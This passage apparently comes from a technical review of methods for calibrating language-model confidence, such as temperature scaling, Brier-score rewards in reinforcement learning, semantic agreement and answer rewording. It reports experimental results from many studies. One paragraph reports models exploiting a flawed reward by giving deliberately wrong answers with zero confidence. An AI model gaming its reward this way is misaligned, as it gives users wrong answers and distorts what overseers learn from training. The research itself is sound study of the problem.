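A temperature fitted on similar questions improved every model's calibration. A temperature fitted on Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than no scaling, though for OLMo it worked almost as well as the one fitted on similar questions. This is a harder test than the one in the 2021 paper, because Alpaca differs from the test questions in both format and subject.

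Jin and colleagues propose training the model to spread out its probabilities while limiting the loss of accuracy. With Alpaca as the training data, this method gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for three of the four models. But it also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling cannot reduce accuracy.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends fitting a new temperature for each model and dataset as a normal part of adapting a general model to a particular use. That is reasonable for a hospital or a bank that has a set of questions with answers it has checked, but it does not help with an assistant that receives questions of every kind.

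### Rewarding only right answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason, using problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of whether a right answer was justified or a lucky guess, or whether a wrong answer was confident or hesitant.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* why this reward favors extreme probabilities. A model maximizes its expected reward by always answering correctly, and without a further term that favors variety, it can do so by putting all its probability on a single correct response. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

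The effect on calibration depends on the measure. Over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of the model's answer probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy moved closer to the model's high confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in only the bins where the model was overconfident. This gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362 for answer probabilities but shrank from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

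### Adding a calibration reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model reasons, gives an answer, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. It is 1 for a right answer given with full confidence, −1 for a wrong answer given with full confidence, and 0 for any answer given with no confidence.

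One might worry that a model could protect its calibration by giving answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. The formula rules this out as a profitable strategy. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (p - q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p - q)^2$$

For any given answer, the reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the model states $q = p$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

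*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the incentive to answer correctly can fail if the Brier term has a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a reward of 0. The Brier term alone has the same flaw. Tan and colleagues also observed models exploiting flawed rewards this way on some questions in practical datasets.

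Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the remaining text would often leave the answer uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
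| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on HotpotQA equals the error rate and the AUROC is at chance level, as they would be for a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ordinary reward improved ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose, and worsened it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The Brier penalty improved both calibration and discrimination. Rescaling with a temperature could not have done both for a model that was equally confident in every answer. In a second experiment, on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 without it, and accuracy was almost the same.

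The model trained with the penalty also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this was not the main cause of the improvement. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

The proof describes the best possible behavior under the reward but does not guarantee that training will produce it. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, it scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A model trained only for right answers, and also asked to state its confidence, scored 40.0%. The difference was much smaller across all five of their benchmarks, 56.5% against 57.4%. They attribute the loss to a conflict in training, in which changes that raise an overconfident model's accuracy tend to raise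 its confidence too. To avoid this, they rewarded the part of the reply that solves the problem separately from the part that states the confidence. This method reached an average accuracy of 60.8%, and its ECE of 0.128 was slightly better than the 0.139 they measured for the combined reward.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another weakness of the combined reward, similar to the one Si and colleagues saw in temperature scaling. The model's stated confidence stayed on a few high values, and training reduced the average penalty without teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model rarely stated low confidence for a wrong answer, so training had few good examples to reinforce. A round of fine-tuning beforehand made the stated values more varied and improved both the Brier score and AUROC. The combined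 reward can teach some discrimination, since Damani and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.69, but that is still far from 1.

### What trained confidence follows

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated why such training only partly carries over. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The correlation between the models' stated predictions and that probability was 0.04 before training. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, since the later predictions came from a small added component that reads the model's internal activations.

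Yax and colleagues compared each prediction with two quantities. One was accuracy, meaning the probability on the right option. The other was consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored any one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $K$ options. Consistency is 0 if the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong option has high consistency and an accuracy near zero.

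On arithmetic, where the training and test questions were very similar, the predictions of the model Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test covered different specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to those used in training.

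Consistency is useful because a model that knows a subject usually favors the right option. But it can't reveal errors that a model makes with high confidence, such as UnifiedQA's confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer "respiration". On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25%, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. The study covers fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so its findings may not fully apply to models that check their work before stating a confidence.

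Training on more varied questions helps to some extent. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, first on trivia alone and then on trivia, arithmetic, programming and story completion. The broader training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that neither version was trained on. Calibration also improved, although the model went from mostly underconfident on these problems to overconfident.

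## Rewording the answers and adding retrieved text

A model can express the same answer in many ways, and the answer's probability is split among them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how to describe Addison, who practiced for months before taking a driving test. The options are "excited", "careless" and "devoted", and the right answer is "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of only 0.04 but gave "dedicated", which means nearly the same, 0.94.

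The example also lists "commitment" at 0.11 and "dedication" at 0.39, so the four probabilities add up to 1.48. The raw probabilities of separate answers to one input cannot add up to more than 1, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the researchers put each wording in turn into the list of options and normalized its probability against those of the other two options. If so, the example shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that "dedicated" took probability away from "devoted".

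Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". They divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings are not at a disadvantage. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. They did not measure whether it improved calibration.

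Competition between wordings can distort confidence even when it cannot change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the answer cannot change if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, leaving 0.15 for all other strings. The gap is 0.25, so the first option wins whatever the other strings mean. But the model's confidence in it is 0.65 if only the listed wordings count, 0.70 if all the other strings are rewordings of it, and 0.55 if they are all rewordings of the second option.

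### Adding up the rewordings

Jiang and colleagues generated rewordings by machine translation. They translated each candidate answer into German in ten ways and translated each result back into English in ten ways. Many of the resulting 100 texts were identical, so they kept the five most frequent ones. The probability of a candidate $Y'$ then became the sum over its rewordings:

$$P(Y') = \sum_{Q \in \text{para}(Y')} P_{LM}(Q \mid X)$$

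Finally, they divided each sum by the total over all candidates, as before. The method needs no further training and no questions with known answers.

The table shows how rewording the answers, temperature scaling and adding retrieved text (explained in the next part) each affect the models trained with the margin loss. The last row combines all three.

| | 3B, multiple choice: accuracy | ECE | 3B, MMLU: accuracy | ECE | 11B, multiple choice: ECE | 11B, MMLU: ECE |
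|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss only | 76.9% | 0.057 | 43.1% | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Rewordings | 76.7% | 0.051 | 42.9% | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.092 |
| Retrieved text | 74.4% | 0.051 | 43.2% | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| Temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.049 | 43.1% | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| All three | 74.8% | 0.044 | 43.1% | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.085 |

For the 3B model, rewording lowered ECE by about 10% on the multiple-choice test sets and by 15% on MMLU. More rewordings improved calibration, but going beyond ten added little. Jiang and colleagues suggest using five to ten.

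On extractive questions, ECE stayed at 0.114, possibly because the candidate spans already overlap in meaning. The paper's extractive example includes both "public official" and "public officials", and both "head of government" and "head of government of a country". Rewording each span separately does not merge these overlapping candidates.

To find out where rewording helps, Jiang and colleagues picked out the candidate answers whose confidence rose by 20% if they were right or fell by 20% if they were wrong. The questions for these candidates averaged 187 in length, compared with 320 for candidates whose confidence did not change. They conclude that rewording is useful mainly for short questions. But some of the test sets come with reading passages and others do not, so the difference may reflect the kind of question rather than its length.

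### Adding text from Wikipedia

Jiang and colleagues also gave the model more evidence. They searched Wikipedia for the article whose words best matched the question and added its first three sentences to the input. On the multiple-choice test sets, this lowered the 3B model's ECE as much as rewording did, but it also reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the model was still mostly overconfident, its confidence must have fallen by more than its accuracy, so the added text would have improved calibration by making the model less confident.

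The drop in accuracy is not surprising, because these test sets include questions about short stories and social situations, which the opening of an encyclopedia article is unlikely to help answer. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, accuracy hardly changed for the 3B model and rose from 48.5% to 49.3% for the 11B model.

Later studies also found that the benefit depends on the retrieved passages and the questions. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), calibration error grows when no retrieved passage is relevant. Irrelevant passages also reduced accuracy on questions the model could answer without retrieval.

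Retrieving text only when the model is unsure works only if the model's confidence can identify the difficult questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested this on three sets of biomedical questions. On MedXpertQA, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, correcting 66 answers and making 13 correct answers wrong. The model's confidence without retrieval had an AUROC of 0.506 on this set, so it was almost useless for deciding when to search. On MMLU-Pro the AUROC was 0.891, but retrieval corrected only 11 answers and made 13 correct answers wrong.

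### How much the combination adds

The best result in the 2021 paper for the 3B model on the multiple-choice test sets came from combining the margin loss, temperature scaling, rewording and retrieval, which lowered ECE from 0.095 to 0.044. The margin loss alone lowered it to 0.057, about three quarters of the total reduction. Adding temperature scaling lowered it to 0.049, and rewording and retrieval together lowered it by only another 0.005.

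Jiang and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, but the evidence is mixed. On MMLU, the 3B model was slightly better calibrated with temperature scaling alone than with the full combination. The same was true of BART and GPT-2 on the multiple-choice test sets. For the 11B model on MMLU, the combination did have the lowest ECE, at 0.085, compared with 0.090 for the best single addition.

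The improvement was larger on the datasets used for training, where ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.042. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the change of subject between the training and test datasets, but the original model also had more room for improvement on the training datasets. The final ECE was almost the same on the training datasets (0.042) and the test datasets (0.044), so the methods also worked well on new multiple-choice datasets.

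According to the paper's introduction, the methods improve calibration "without sacrificing accuracy". That is true of fine-tuning and temperature scaling for UnifiedQA, but not of the combination. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test sets fell from 76.9% to 74.8% for the 3B model and from 81.6% to 80.7% for the 11B model. BART's accuracy fell much more, from 66.2% to 59.1%. About three of those seven points came with the margin loss, and retrieval alone accounted for another three. For a user who needs right answers, a two-point drop in accuracy may well outweigh a reduction in ECE from 0.049 to 0.044.

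### Calibration over meanings

Translation produces only a few rewordings, and the model might never write some of them. Sampling the model's own replies avoids this limitation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple define the probability of a meaning $k$ as the total probability of every reply with that meaning:

$$P(k \mid X) = \sum_{Y:\, B(Y) = k} P_{LM}(Y \mid X)$$

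$B$ is a procedure that assigns each reply to a meaning, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count as one answer. No one can list every possible reply, so the researchers sampled 50 replies to each question and counted how many had each meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.70. For factual questions, another language model reduced each reply to a short answer and judged which answers were equivalent. For mathematics, extracting and comparing the final results was usually enough.

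The comparison no longer needs a list of candidates, so it can be used to test the free-form answers that Jiang and colleagues left out. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. Their accuracy varied widely but had no visible relation to their calibration error.

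### Why pre-training might produce calibration

Pre-training has no explicit objective for calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration arises anyway, because a simple change to a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss.

Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's probability is on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Pre-training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. The part of this loss that depends on the split between the favored meaning and everything else is

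$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model scaled down the probabilities of all wordings of the favored meaning until they totaled 60%, this part of the loss would fall to about 0.673 and the rest would not change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

The proof does not show that real training reaches this point. For that, they assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, which has only partial theoretical support. The adjustment must also be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make a Paris-type answer less likely, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onward. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how its replies will divide among meanings, though it does not need to predict which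 meaning is right.

The researchers tested this condition by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models. Given a school mathematics problem, the add-on had to predict, without intermediate steps, the distribution of the model's final answers. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was usually well calibrated. The add-on did worst when the original model reasoned step by step, and the model was also poorly calibrated in those cases. This supports the explanation, but a correlation over 15 combinations of model size and answer style is not strong evidence for the mechanism.

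The argument does not apply to models after reinforcement learning or preference training, because these do not minimize the same loss. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to correct this during reinforcement learning by rewarding correctness together with agreement in meaning among a model's replies.

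UnifiedQA was overconfident without any preference training. The Apple paper's discussion of image classifiers suggests one possible explanation. Developers often keep training a classifier because its accuracy is still improving, even after its loss on new examples has begun to rise, and this makes the classifier overconfident. UnifiedQA's fine-tuning may also have continued past that point, but neither paper tested this.

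### Step-by-step answers

Allowing base models to reason before answering made them underconfident on mathematics problems. On the school problems, the most common answer among the 50 replies was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the replies gave it. If 60% of the replies agree on the right answer and the rest scatter, the measured confidence is 0.60, while the most common answer is right close to 100% of the time. A confidence of 0.60 is too low for the majority answer, but it would be about right for a user who sees only one reply. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems.

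Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached a more favorable conclusion about long answers. They collected 685,000 replies from 12 post-trained models, including reasoning models, mostly to science questions. Confidence based on agreement among ten replies was well calibrated across the models and datasets. Neither the models' stated confidence nor the product of token-level confidences was well calibrated. For an answer of hundreds of tokens, the product is close to zero whether or not the answer is right.

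The two studies used different methods, so their results do not directly conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model reason about each option separately and judge it right or wrong, whereas the Apple researchers used open questions and scored the most common answer. Müller and colleagues also summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This correlation could be perfect even if confidence were always too high by the same amount, but their reliability diagrams were also well aligned. They warn that agreement between replies fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake, when a question is ambiguous, or when the answers are grouped wrongly. Measuring agreement also multiplies the computation needed to answer a question by the number of replies.

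### Rewording the question

A model's answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) used translation to reword questions and passages instead of answers. They fed the model's internal representation of the reworded text to a separate program that predicted whether the answer was right. In one test, rewording the passages raised the predictor's AUROC from 0.685 to 0.703, while rewording the questions lowered it to 0.679.

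Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, instead compared a model's answers to different wordings of a question, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They sampled 12 replies per question, either all from one wording or two from each of six wordings, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows how well these differences predicted wrong answers for two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

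| AUROC | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat model, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base model, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat model, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording helped the chat model on both datasets and made almost no difference to the base model. Cox and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes a model's answers depend more on the exact words of the question. They call their results calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination. Still, asking a chat model a question in several ways is a better use of 12 replies than repeating the same wording.

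### Questions with several right answers

Adding up wordings works for "devoted" and "dedicated" because they are the same answer, but it does not help when a question has several different right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 replies, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Measuring confidence by agreement gives acetaminophen only 0.3, although 90% of the replies are right. When the question is which active ingredient Tylenol contains, 18 of 20 replies name acetaminophen, which gives it a confidence of 0.9.

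Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average confidence, measured by how much its replies agreed, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. This fall was almost three times as large as the 8B version's. The larger model could produce more of the right answers, so its replies agreed less.

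The 2021 method has the same limitation, since it makes the confidences of all candidates add up to 1. If two candidates are right, perfectly calibrated confidences would have to add up to 2. Ordinary multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because each question has one right option, but users' questions often have more than one right answer.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the raw probabilities of all the sampled answers, including answers with different meanings. On a mixture of questions with one to six right answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On questions with a single right answer, the two methods did about equally well. The improvement is small, and the sum measures only how much probability is concentrated on a few answers. A model gets the same score whether it divides its probability evenly between two right answers or between a right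 answer and a wrong one.
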